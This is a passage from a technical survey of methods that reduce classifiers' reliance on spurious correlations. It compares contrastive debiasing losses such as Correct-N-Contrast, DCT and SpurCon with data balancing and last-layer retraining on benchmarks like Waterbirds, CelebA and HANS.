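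The alignment gap also depends on the scale of the representations. If an encoder makes all its vectors ten times shorter, the gap becomes ten times smaller. The final layer can compensate with weights ten times larger, which leaves every prediction and $B\,C_1 A_y$ unchanged. If the weights don't grow, the class scores move closer together and the average loss usually rises. A smaller gap is therefore evidence of less bias only if the models being compared have representations and weights of similar scale.

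The contrastive loss in Correct-N-Contrast doesn't control this scale, because it divides each vector by its length before comparing them. Two vectors that point the same way but have lengths of 1 and 10 become identical after this division, although the distance between them in the theorem is 9.

A large gap doesn't prove that a classifier is biased. The gap averages over pairs of individual samples, so it also grows when the samples within each group are spread out. In the arrangement that DCWP's spread term favours, each cow on grass is 60 degrees from the cow on sand. On a sphere of radius 1, the gap is then 1, but a linear classifier can still separate all the cows from all the camels. The theorem supports pulling bias-conflicting samples toward their class, but not pushing bias-aligned samples apart.

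### Why bias-aligned samples start out closer together

Park and colleagues offer a different justification for DCWP's two terms. They show that correlated features make bias-aligned samples similar to one another before training starts. Their example reuses the inputs from their pruning theory, which have one reliable feature and $D$ spurious ones that each match the label with probability $p$. Every feature is 1 or −1. The encoder is a linear map whose initial weights leave the angles between inputs unchanged.

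The cosine similarity of two samples is then the sum of the products of their features, divided by $D+1$. For two samples of the same class, the reliable feature always contributes 1. If both samples come from the biased training data, each spurious feature contributes $(2p-1)^2$ on average. If one sample instead comes from unbiased data, where the spurious features are random, they contribute nothing on average. The expected similarities are

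$$\frac{1 + D(2p-1)^2}{D+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{D+1}.$$

With 15 spurious features that match the label 95% of the time, the similarity is $13.15/16 \approx 0.82$ between two biased samples and $1/16 \approx 0.06$ between a biased and an unbiased one. If the features match the label only 60% of the time, the first similarity falls to 0.10, so nearly all the difference between the two similarities comes from how strongly the spurious features correlate with the label.

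The unbiased sample in the lemma has random spurious features. A cow on sand is a harder case because its background points to the wrong class. The same calculation can cover samples in which every spurious feature contradicts the label:

| Sample compared with a typical cow | Expected cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| another typical cow | 0.82 |
| cow with random spurious features | 0.06 |
| cow with all spurious features reversed | −0.78 |
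| camel with all spurious features reversed | 0.78 |
| typical camel | −0.82 |

Before training, then, a typical cow looks much more like an atypical camel than like an atypical cow. Training has to reverse this order.

Park and colleagues use the lemma to justify both terms of their loss, but it supports the pull term more clearly than the spread term. Keeping only the weights on the reliable feature would solve the problem in this example, as they point out, but it would raise both similarities to 1, so typical cows would end up closer together than before. Since the ideal representation keeps typical cows together, pushing them apart can at most weaken the spurious features during training.

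The lemma covers only the initial weights. Park and colleagues suggest that training could make the imbalance worse if the encoder learns mostly spurious features, but they do not prove it. They trained a linear classifier on data with 15 spurious features. As the correlation approached 100%, the average weight on a spurious feature rose to about the same as the weight on the reliable one.

### Measurements on Colored MNIST

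Zhang and colleagues tested whether the alignment gap tracks worst-group accuracy in real networks. They trained ERM networks on versions of their five-class Colored MNIST with increasingly strong correlations between digit and colour. As the correlation grew stronger, worst-group accuracy fell and the alignment gap rose.

They also estimated how much information the representations contain about the class and about the colour. For the class, they fitted a linear classifier to the representations $z_i$ of the $n$ test images and computed

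$$\hat{I}(Y;Z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{y} p(y \mid z_i)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid z_i)}{p(y)},$$

where $p(y \mid z_i)$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $y$, and $p(y)$ is the share of that class in the data. This is an estimate of the mutual information between class and representation. It is zero if the classifier learns nothing from the representation beyond the overall class shares, and it grows as the predictions become more confident. The same formula with colours instead of classes gives $\hat{I}(A;Z)$. Both estimates capture only what a linear layer can read, which is appropriate here because the network's own final layer is linear.

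When the correlation was stronger, the representations contained more information about colour and less about the digit. Zhang and colleagues also recorded the estimates after each epoch. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when the representations contained a lot of information about colour, especially when they contained more about colour than about the digit. This happened even when they still contained a lot about the digit.

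Just Train Twice and Correct-N-Contrast fit the same pattern. Both kept worst-group accuracy high where ERM failed, and Correct-N-Contrast had the smallest alignment gap throughout. Representations from Just Train Twice contained slightly more information about the digit than those from Correct-N-Contrast, but also much more about colour. When 99.9% of the digits had their usual colour, only Correct-N-Contrast produced representations with more information about the digit than about colour.

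### Correlation and cause

These measurements don't show that a smaller gap causes better worst-group accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues varied the training data or the training method, and either can change both the gap and the accuracy. For example, a stronger correlation between digit and colour also leaves fewer bias-conflicting digits to learn from.

We can look more closely at their sampling experiments on Waterbirds because they published the gap and the information estimates for each version of Correct-N-Contrast. The information is in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. On this test set, knowing the background completely would be 0.693 nats of information, and knowing the type of bird completely would be 0.529.

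| Version | Worst-group accuracy | Alignment gap | Information about the bird | Information about the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.002 |
| Negatives with the same prediction, any class | 86.1% | 0.667 | 0.350 | 0.016 |
| Negatives of another class, any prediction | 82.2% | 0.622 | 0.359 | 0.160 |
| SupCon | 62.3% | 0.693 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| Distance to positives only, no contrastive loss | 82.3% | 0.216 | 0.252 | 0.327 |

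Among the first four versions, information about the background exactly predicts how they rank by worst-group accuracy. The alignment gap does not, because the second version has both a larger gap and higher accuracy than the third. The gaps also differ little. SupCon's gap is only 15% larger than Correct-N-Contrast's, but its worst-group accuracy is 26 points lower.

SupCon's representations contain as much information about the bird as those of Correct-N-Contrast. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so this information can't come from the background. The encoder had evidently learned to recognize the birds, and SupCon failed because its final layer also used the background. This agrees with later evidence that the features from ordinary training are often good enough. Alignment would then help by removing background information that the final layer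 would otherwise use.

The last row comes closest to an experiment on the gap itself, because that network was trained directly to reduce the distance between the anchor and its positives. Its gap was about a third of Correct-N-Contrast's, but its representations contained far more information about the background, and its worst-group accuracy was about six points lower. This assumes, as before, that the published table swaps the two accuracy columns. On CelebA, the same change reduced the gap from 0.300 to 0.259, and worst-group accuracy again fell by about six points.

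Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the missing negatives, because without them nothing in that loss separates birds of different types on the same background. Shorter vectors could also explain part of it, since they would reduce the alignment gap but a linear classifier could still read the background from them by using larger weights. Whatever the reason, reducing the gap is not enough to remove the shortcut, and the size of the gap does not reliably indicate how much of the shortcut remains.

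### Splitting the error into a spurious and a core part

The alignment gap measures every difference between two groups, including those the final layer ignores. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) measures only the differences that affect the classifier's score, and uses this analysis to design a method called SCER.

They consider two classes and two backgrounds and assume that the representations in each group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Let $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ be the difference between the mean representations of the two classes on the same background, and $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ the difference between the means of the same class on the two backgrounds. For a linear classifier with weights $\beta$, define

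$$c = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma\, \beta}}, \qquad s = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma\, \beta}}.$$

The core part $c$ is how far changing the animal moves the classifier's score, in standard deviations, and the spurious part $s$ is how far changing the background moves it. Suppose that bias-conflicting samples are almost absent from the training data, so the classifier places its threshold halfway between cows on grass and camels on sand. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the error rates are

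$$\text{bias-aligned: } \Phi\left(-\frac{c+s}{2}\right), \qquad \text{bias-conflicting: } \Phi\left(\frac{s-c}{2}\right).$$

For bias-aligned samples, the background adds to the evidence from the animal, and for bias-conflicting samples it counts against it. A few values show the consequences:

| Core part $c$ | Spurious part $s$ | Error on bias-aligned samples | Error on bias-conflicting samples |
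|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.6% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Removing the shortcut while $c$ stays at 2 reduces the worst-group error from 50% to 15.9%, but it raises the error on typical samples from 2.3% to 15.9%. This would explain why debiasing often lowers average accuracy. Doubling the core part while keeping the shortcut reduces the worst-group error just as much and also lowers the error on typical samples. Debiasing therefore needs to separate the classes as well as make the groups within each class alike.

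The formula also shows that the alignment gap can be misleading, because it can be large even when the background has no effect on the prediction. This happens when the difference between the two groups in representation space is at a right angle to $\beta$, which makes $s$ zero.

SCER adds both parts to the loss of Group DRO:

$$L = L_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\, s - \lambda_{\text{core}}\, c.$$

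It computes $s$ and $c$ from the mean representation of each group, so it doesn't compare individual samples and isn't a contrastive method. It needs a group label for every training sample.

As published, the loss may not control the quantities in the theorem. A neural network has a separate weight vector for each class, and the loss averages $s$ and $c$ over these vectors. With two classes, only the difference between the vectors affects the prediction, so adding the same vector to both can change the SCER terms without changing any prediction. If the two vectors are exact opposites, their contributions to the averages cancel. Good results are therefore only indirect support for the theory.

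Park, Kim and colleagues compare SCER with published results for Group DRO under two protocols. The second protocol uses Group DRO with early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Group DRO | SCER | Group DRO, early stopping | SCER, second protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6% | 91.2% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| CelebA | 89.0% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| MultiNLI | 76.0% | 76.8% | 73.5% | 77.9% |
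| CivilComments | 70.6% | 74.0% | 80.4% | 82.9% |

CivilComments has 16 groups in the first protocol and four in the second. SCER's 12.6-point lead on Waterbirds shrinks to one point against the better version of Group DRO, and Liu and colleagues had already reported 91.4% for Group DRO there. A method that retrains only the last layer of an ERM network also came close to SCER in the first protocol, with 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA.

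SCER's advantage is clearer when bias-conflicting samples are extremely rare. Park, Kim and colleagues tested this on a Colored MNIST with two classes and two colours. A quarter of its labels are wrong, so even a classifier that recognized every digit would score about 75%. With a correlation of 80%, SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.6% and Group DRO 73.1%. At 99%, SCER reached 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for Group DRO and 47.5% for the best competing method.

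With no training samples from one of the four groups, SCER reached 59.6% and Group DRO reached 44.1%. Group DRO can't give more weight to a group that has no samples. SCER may do better because the three remaining groups are enough to estimate both directions. One class still appears in both colours, and one colour still appears in both classes.

The experiments only partly confirm that both terms are necessary. On Colored MNIST with a correlation of 95%, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with neither term, 71.6% with either one alone and 72.8% with both. On CelebA, it was 89.0% with neither, 91.1% with only the spurious term, 91.0% with only the core term and at best 91.4% with both. The 89.0% equals the published figure for Group DRO, so part of the gain on CelebA may come from other differences in training.

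SCER can also work with inferred groups. Park, Kim and colleagues combined it with an older method that infers groups from the errors of an ERM model. On Colored MNIST, when more than 95% of the inferred groups were correct, SCER had an average test accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for Group DRO. When only about 70% were correct, SCER had 65.1% and Group DRO had 54.6%.

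## How does the method work on text and on pretrained models?

A supervised contrastive loss acts on the vectors an encoder produces, so it works the same way on text and images. The shortcuts are different in text, where they may be a single word or the overlap between two sentences. Text encoders and large image encoders such as CLIP come pretrained, and researchers often freeze them. A frozen encoder's weights can't change, so the loss has to train a small network on top of it.

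### Shortcuts made of words

In MultiNLI (MNLI), a model must decide whether the first sentence of a pair (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains the word "never". A model can therefore take a shortcut by predicting contradiction whenever it sees that word, or entailment whenever the two sentences share most of their words.

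The HANS test set targets this second habit. "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" contains every word of "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not entail it. Each HANS hypothesis reuses words from the premise, copies an unbroken stretch of it, or copies a complete grammatical unit from it. The labels are "entailment" and "non-entailment", and *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) explains that a prediction of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

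### The debiasing contrastive loss for text

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, fine-tuned the language model BERT with a contrastive loss that they call debiasing contrastive learning, or DCT. Their bias-capturing model is TinyBERT, which is too small to learn much beyond surface patterns. The sampling works as follows:

1. Train TinyBERT on the whole training set and keep a copy from each epoch.
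2. Collect the samples for which it gives a wrong class a probability of at least 0.6. These form the debiasing set.
3. For each anchor, take as positives the 150 samples of its class in the debiasing set that are least similar to it.
4. In each epoch, find the sample of another class that is closest to the anchor in that epoch's copy of TinyBERT, and add it to the other negatives.

For an entailment pair with many shared words, the positives would be entailment pairs with few shared words, and the closest negative would be a non-entailment pair with many. The chosen negative changes from epoch to epoch because TinyBERT learns different surface patterns at different times.

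The loss for an anchor is

$$L_i^{\text{DCT}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z'_p/\tau)}{\sum_{n \in N(i)} \exp(z_i^\top z'_n/\tau)},$$

with a temperature of 0.04. As printed, the denominator contains only negatives, as in the first part of ConTeX, so even close positives pull with full weight. This does less harm than in ConTeX, because here the positives are mostly bias-conflicting.

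The vectors $z'$ come from a second network, the momentum encoder, which addresses a problem that BiasCon also has: an ordinary batch contains too few useful positives. Lyu and colleagues keep a long queue of representations from earlier batches and compare each anchor with those. If the encoder changed quickly, the older vectors in the queue would no longer be comparable with the newer ones. The momentum encoder therefore follows the trained encoder slowly. In the usual form of this technique, its weights change at each step by

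$$\theta' \leftarrow m\,\theta' + (1-m)\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of the trained encoder. With $m = 0.999$, the value in the paper, the starting weights still make up 37% of $\theta'$ after 1,000 steps. The published formula has $m$ and $1-m$ the other way round, which would make the second encoder an almost exact copy of the first and defeat its purpose. This is probably a misprint.

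Gradients flow only through the anchor, so, unlike in SupCon, a positive doesn't move toward the anchor. A bias-conflicting anchor also gets its positives from the debiasing set, so the loss never pulls it directly toward the typical samples of its class. The full objective weights the contrastive loss by 0.1 and cross-entropy by 0.9.

### Results on standard and adversarial test sets

Lyu and colleagues trained models on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER, and tested each model on ordinary data and on a matching adversarial set. SNLI is similar to MNLI, and its adversarial set changes the word order. In FEVER, a model checks a claim against evidence. The rival methods in the table use the same TinyBERT model, but only to adjust the training loss.

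| Method | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scrambled word order | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.2% | 61.2% | 90.6% | 72.7% | 87.1% | 56.5% |
| Reweighting | 82.6% | 66.2% | 86.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 61.6% |
| Product of experts | 81.6% | 67.3% | 83.7% | 79.5% | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| DCT | 84.2% | 68.3% | 90.6% | 86.4% | 87.1% | 63.3% |

DCT's clearest advantage is that it did not lower scores on the ordinary test sets, while reweighting and product of experts lowered them by 1.6 to 6.9 points. On HANS, DCT beats product of experts by only one point, which is about as much as results varied between runs.

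The contrastive loss also removed some information about the bias from the representations. Lyu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect word overlap from the representations, and its accuracy was 88.8% for ordinary BERT, 92.4% for product of experts and 85.4% for DCT. For negation words, the figures were 85.4%, 86.7% and 80.3%. The older methods made the shortcut easier to detect in the representations, even though they taught the final layer to rely on it less. DCT made it harder to detect, but most of the information remained.

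Plain SupCon, with random positives and negatives, reached 63.2% on HANS, two points more than ordinary training. Choosing only the negatives gave 65.9%, choosing only the positives gave 65.8%, and choosing both gave 68.3%. As with Correct-N-Contrast, most of the gain comes from how the pairs are selected. However, part of the gain from choosing positives may come from oversampling, because Lyu and colleagues also add the debiasing set to the training data.

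There are two reasons to treat the HANS result with caution. First, the published threshold of 0.6 did best on HANS, and at the four other thresholds tested, DCT scored between 64.9% and 67.1%, below product of experts. Second, Lyu and colleagues trained for five epochs, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT for more than 10 significantly improves its HANS accuracy without any debiasing.

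More recent text debiasing can work without a contrastive loss. In UNMASK, a language model proposes surface patterns as short programs, such as a test for the word "never". The method edits sentences to remove these patterns and keeps the ones whose removal changes the classifier's prediction. It then groups the training data by those patterns and retrains only the classifier's last layer on balanced groups, which is called deep feature reweighting (DFR). This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. Ravuru and Srivastava also found that RoBERTa, a later model of the same type as BERT, did not use the contradiction patterns that BERT relied on, so some shortcuts disappear with better pretraining.

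On CivilComments, UNMASK matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of DFR with human group labels. Correct-N-Contrast came close, but its average accuracy was 5.5 points below DFR's, according to *Let Samples Speak* (2025).

### Contrastive adapters on frozen features

CLIP can classify an image without further training. It turns a phrase for each class, such as "This is a picture of a waterbird", into a vector and picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) tested 11 pretrained models this way on nine datasets and found gaps of up to 80.7 points between average and worst-group accuracy.

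Training a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features can lower worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it fell from 74.0% to 11.9% for one version of CLIP. In this case, the shortcut evidently came from the new training data, not from pretraining.

Zhang and Ré's remedy is an adapter, a two-layer network that takes a frozen image vector and outputs a new vector of the same size. It has about 1% as many weights as a standard image network. They train it with two losses in alternation. For the contrastive loss, they choose samples by CLIP's own predictions or, on Waterbirds and CelebA, by clustering CLIP's features:

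- The anchor is an image that this first guess gets wrong.
- The positives are images of the same class that it gets right.
- The negatives are a random selection from the anchor's nearest neighbours in other classes.

The contrastive loss has the same form as ε-SupInfoNCE without a margin, with one positive and all the negatives in each denominator. The second loss is a cross-entropy that draws each image toward the text vector of its class. For this loss, the method repeats the misclassified images until they are as common as the others.

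The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, for a small and a large version of CLIP. DFR uses guessed groups, and its row shows the better of two versions.

| Method | Waterbirds, small | CelebA, small | Waterbirds, large | CelebA, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| Linear classifier | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
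| Adapter, ordinary training | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.7 / 94.2 |
| DFR | 63.9 / 91.8 | 89.6 / 91.8 | 65.9 / 96.1 | 83.7 / 91.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |

The contrastive adapter led by a wide margin on Waterbirds, but DFR came within a point of it on CelebA. CLIP's features must therefore contain enough information to predict the class, even though CLIP's own predictions fail on the minority groups.

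Zhang and Ré also trained with the rebalanced cross-entropy alone, an experiment that is missing for Correct-N-Contrast. Averaged over five versions of CLIP, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 65.4% without the contrastive loss and 83.3% with it. The contrastive loss alone gave 56.3%, with large differences between runs. For both CLIP versions in the table, rebalancing without the contrastive loss did slightly worse than ordinary adapter training, so the benefit on this dataset seems to come from comparing samples.

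It probably doesn't come from choosing close negatives, though. On Waterbirds, the adapter draws its negatives from the 4,096 nearest images of the other class, but the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so the adapter is drawing from the whole class.

Contrastive adapters did worse than ordinary ones when the groups were of similar size. On a dataset of 17 kinds of animal, each with several subtypes, the contrastive adapter reached a worst-group accuracy of 62.0% with the small CLIP, compared with 70.7% for the ordinary one. On text, the results were mixed. With frozen features from the language model GPT-Neo, contrastive adapters reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.9% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 79.4% without training and 87.2% for ordinary adapters. On CivilComments, they had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods compared, but it was only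 50.1%, and their average accuracy of 54.2% was only slightly above chance. Zhang and Ré warn that an adapter can't recover information that the frozen features lack.

### Contrastive fine-tuning of CLIP

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, also freeze CLIP's encoders but retrain the layers that map images and text into their shared space. To find shortcuts, they run an object detector on the images and compare CLIP's accuracy with and without each detected object. For example, CLIP recognized baby pacifiers far less often in pictures without a baby. A person then decides whether the object is a legitimate cue.

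Their method adds three terms to CLIP's loss, which matches images with captions. Two are supervised contrastive losses on the class, one for images and one for captions. The third is a contrastive loss on the spurious attribute, for either images or captions. It pulls together samples with the same attribute and pushes apart those with different attributes.

This attribute term does the opposite of BiasCon, because it pushes a waterbird on land away from a waterbird on water. In principle, it could still help by giving the background a separate direction in the representation. The analysis behind SCER showed that a background direction at a right angle to the classifier's weights has no effect on the prediction, but the loss doesn't require that angle.

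| Method | Waterbirds, small CLIP | Waterbirds, large CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 44.9 / 90.8 | 34.0 / 88.5 |
| ERM | 54.4 / 93.5 | 58.1 / 96.8 |
| Group DRO | 73.7 / 83.3 | 90.8 / 94.1 |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss | 77.1 / 81.3 | 89.7 / 97.2 |
| With class terms and attribute term for images | 77.5 / 83.2 | 90.5 / 96.9 |

The abstract highlights gains of 23 and 32 points in worst-group accuracy over ERM, but fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss produced nearly all of that improvement. The added terms contributed less than one point. No experiment used the class terms without an attribute term, so the results don't show whether the attribute term helps.

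Yang and colleagues see more benefit when they examine heat maps of the image regions that affect the prediction. They score these maps from 0 to 1 by how well they cover the bird. In the worst group, the extra terms raised the score from 0.128 to 0.587 for the small CLIP, but only from 0.697 to 0.709 for the large one.

Newer methods for pretrained models often change the features or the last layer, without a contrastive loss. *$A^2$* (2026) describes two that require no training. RoboShot uses a language model to describe helpful and misleading properties, then strengthens or suppresses parts of CLIP's vectors based on those descriptions, while TIE shifts an image's vector away from the spurious attribute. *HSFM* (2026) learns edits to the features of training images and improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA with CLIP. When an image generator turns the edited features back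 into pictures, waterbirds that were on water appear on land. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrains only the last layer on frozen features from CLIP and three other encoders. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% under ERM, while methods designed for robustness averaged between 63% and 95%.

### SpurCon: three kinds of positives

SpurCon keeps the idea of a small trainable network on frozen features but adds information that medical datasets often have, such as which images come from the same patient. Two X-rays of one patient may differ in little except a chest tube, so comparing them isolates the effect of the tube. The method sorts the positives for each anchor into three sets:

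| Positives | Weight $\alpha_k$ |
|---|---|
| same patient and diagnosis, different spurious cue | 4 |
| same patient, diagnosis and spurious cue | 2 |
| same diagnosis, different patient | 1 |

With $\pi_{ip}$ as the softmax share from SupCon, the loss for an anchor is

$$L_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p \in P_k(i)} \log \pi_{ip}.$$

The loss averages over each set separately, so rare pairs count for much more than the weights suggest. If the three sets contain 1, 9 and 90 images, SupCon gives each image 1% of the total weight. SpurCon gives 57% to the single image in the first set, 3.2% to each image in the second and 0.16% to each in the third.

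The first set matters only if the batch contains such pairs. For Waterbirds, SpurCon uses a sampler that favours images of the same species, with species replacing the patient as the identity. Because the medical datasets are so unbalanced, it uses a different sampler for them, one that ensures each batch covers all the groups.

The method needs a class label for every image and, ideally, an identity such as a patient number. It needs bias labels for only 10 images per group, where a group is one combination of class and cue value. With two classes and a cue that is either present or absent, that makes 40 images. SpurCon averages the frozen features of these images for each cue value, then gives every other image the bias label of the nearest average. Someone must still know what the cue is and find examples in every group.

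*SpurCon* reports results on Waterbirds and two medical datasets. The CheXpert task is to tell X-rays of a collapsed lung from normal ones, and the cue is a medical device. The ISIC 2020 task is to recognize malignant skin lesions, and the cue is a ruler in the photograph. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
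| Logistic regression on frozen features | 58.1 / 89.0 | 35.6 / 63.9 | 0.0 / 98.2 |
| The same, with rare groups weighted more | 79.4 / 88.6 | 71.0 / 80.0 | 58.6 / 74.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.5 / 89.1 | 57.3 / 71.1 | 51.0 / 91.4 |
| Contrastive adapters | 77.7 / 86.1 | 50.8 / 67.2 | 24.6 / 68.3 |
| SpurCon | 87.1 / 94.5 | 73.0 / 80.7 | 65.0 / 80.3 |

SpurCon had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Its large lead over contrastive adapters on medical images is misleading, though, because the adapters used ordinary CLIP features while SpurCon used features from BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images. Weighted logistic regression is a fairer comparison, since it used the same features and the same guessed bias labels as SpurCon. SpurCon's worst-group accuracy was higher than logistic regression's by 7.7 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CheXpert and 6.4 on ISIC 2020.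 On Waterbirds, SpurCon also used each bird's species, which logistic regression did not.

The ISIC result provides little evidence about shortcuts. In the training and validation data, 24% of malignant lesions and 13% of benign ones appear with a ruler, so the ruler is only a weak clue. Class imbalance is a bigger problem, since fewer than 2% of the lesions are malignant. A classifier that called every lesion benign would score 98.2% on average and 0% on the worst group, the same as the unweighted logistic regression. The smallest test group has only 27 images, so one image changes its accuracy by 3.7 points.

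The three-way weighting may not matter much on ISIC either. Raising the first weight from 4 to 50,000 increased validation worst-group accuracy only from 67.5% to 67.7%, possibly because the balanced sampler rarely puts two suitable images of the same patient in a batch. The loss would then act almost entirely on the third set, much like SupCon with balanced batches.

The weights made a clear difference on an artificial dataset of shapes with one or two holes, in which 95% of each class had its usual background. With true bias labels, worst-group accuracy was 61.2% for SupCon, 60.3% with three equal weights and 80.7% when the weights decreased from the first set to the third. Oddly, equal weights didn't help, even though averaging within each set should already favour the rare pairs.

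Wrong bias labels reduce the benefit. On ISIC 2020, worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 58.9% when 20% of the expert's labels were wrong, about the same as for weighted logistic regression. When 20% of the guessed labels were wrong instead, it fell to 54.7%.

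## How much does the contrastive term add over simpler methods?

Besides changing the loss, contrastive debiasing methods usually show the network more bias-conflicting samples, sometimes add random changes to the images, and usually choose their settings on a validation set with group labels. Any of these could raise worst-group accuracy without a contrastive term, and earlier ablations give some evidence for this. In DCWP, extra weight on the conflicting samples added 30 points on coloured digits, while the alignment loss added three to six. On Biased MNIST, published results for BiasCon range from 15% to 94.5% at the same level of bias, depending on the sampling, the image changes and other training details.

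### Balancing the data

The simplest alternative is ordinary training on balanced data. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared several forms of balancing with Just Train Twice and Group DRO. Class balancing draws every class equally often and needs no bias labels. Group subsampling discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

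| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Class balancing | no | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. A pretrained network fine-tuned on those 224 images did slightly better than Group DRO trained on the full set. Group DRO had a large lead only on MultiNLI.

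The comparison includes no contrastive method. Published results for Correct-N-Contrast with true bias labels are 1.0 points higher on Waterbirds and 3.6 points higher on CelebA than those for group subsampling, which also uses true bias labels. However, the subsampling results varied between runs by 1.1 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 points on CelebA, and different researchers tuned the two methods.

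### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) doesn't change the encoder at all. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe the following procedure:

1. Train a network on the biased data with ERM.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. Take a small held-out set with the same number of samples from every group, and compute their representations.
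4. Fit a new last layer to these representations by logistic regression, with a penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero.

They repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The method assumes that the encoder has learned both the bird and the background, and that the old last layer merely gives the background too much weight. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds and then tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without bias-conflicting images, it rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

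The next table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 | 55.6 / 92.1 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | tuning | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 68.9 / 81.7 |
| DFR | last layer and tuning | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
| Group DRO | whole network and tuning | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

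DFR beat Correct-N-Contrast by 4.4 points on Waterbirds and was within about a point of it on the other two datasets. Its average accuracy was higher on all three. The conditions weren't equal, because the Correct-N-Contrast figures came from Zhang and colleagues' published results, and DFR trains its last layer on validation images whose group labels Correct-N-Contrast uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should train on them.

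Last-layer methods are also much faster to train. Li and colleagues report that CHORD, which retrains only the last layer, takes 13.9 seconds on CelebA once the ERM network is trained and its representations are stored. The contrastive stage of Correct-N-Contrast took 32 hours on the same dataset.

### Better features or a better last layer?

DFR can also test whether another training method improves the encoder. If the method does, its lead over ERM should remain after both networks get a new last layer fitted to the same balanced data. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports this test on four image datasets and two text datasets.

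On Waterbirds, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% and ERM had 68.8%. With new last layers, Group DRO had 90.0% and ERM had 91.1%. With this change, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets. The best Group DRO networks gained almost nothing from a new last layer, except on satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO mainly improves how the last layer weights the features.

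They tested reweighting and Group DRO but no contrastive debiasing loss, so the result may not hold for Correct-N-Contrast or DCWP. A direct test would fit new last layers to an ERM encoder and a contrastively trained one, using the same balanced images for both. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that plain SupCon's representations contained as much information about the bird as Correct-N-Contrast's.

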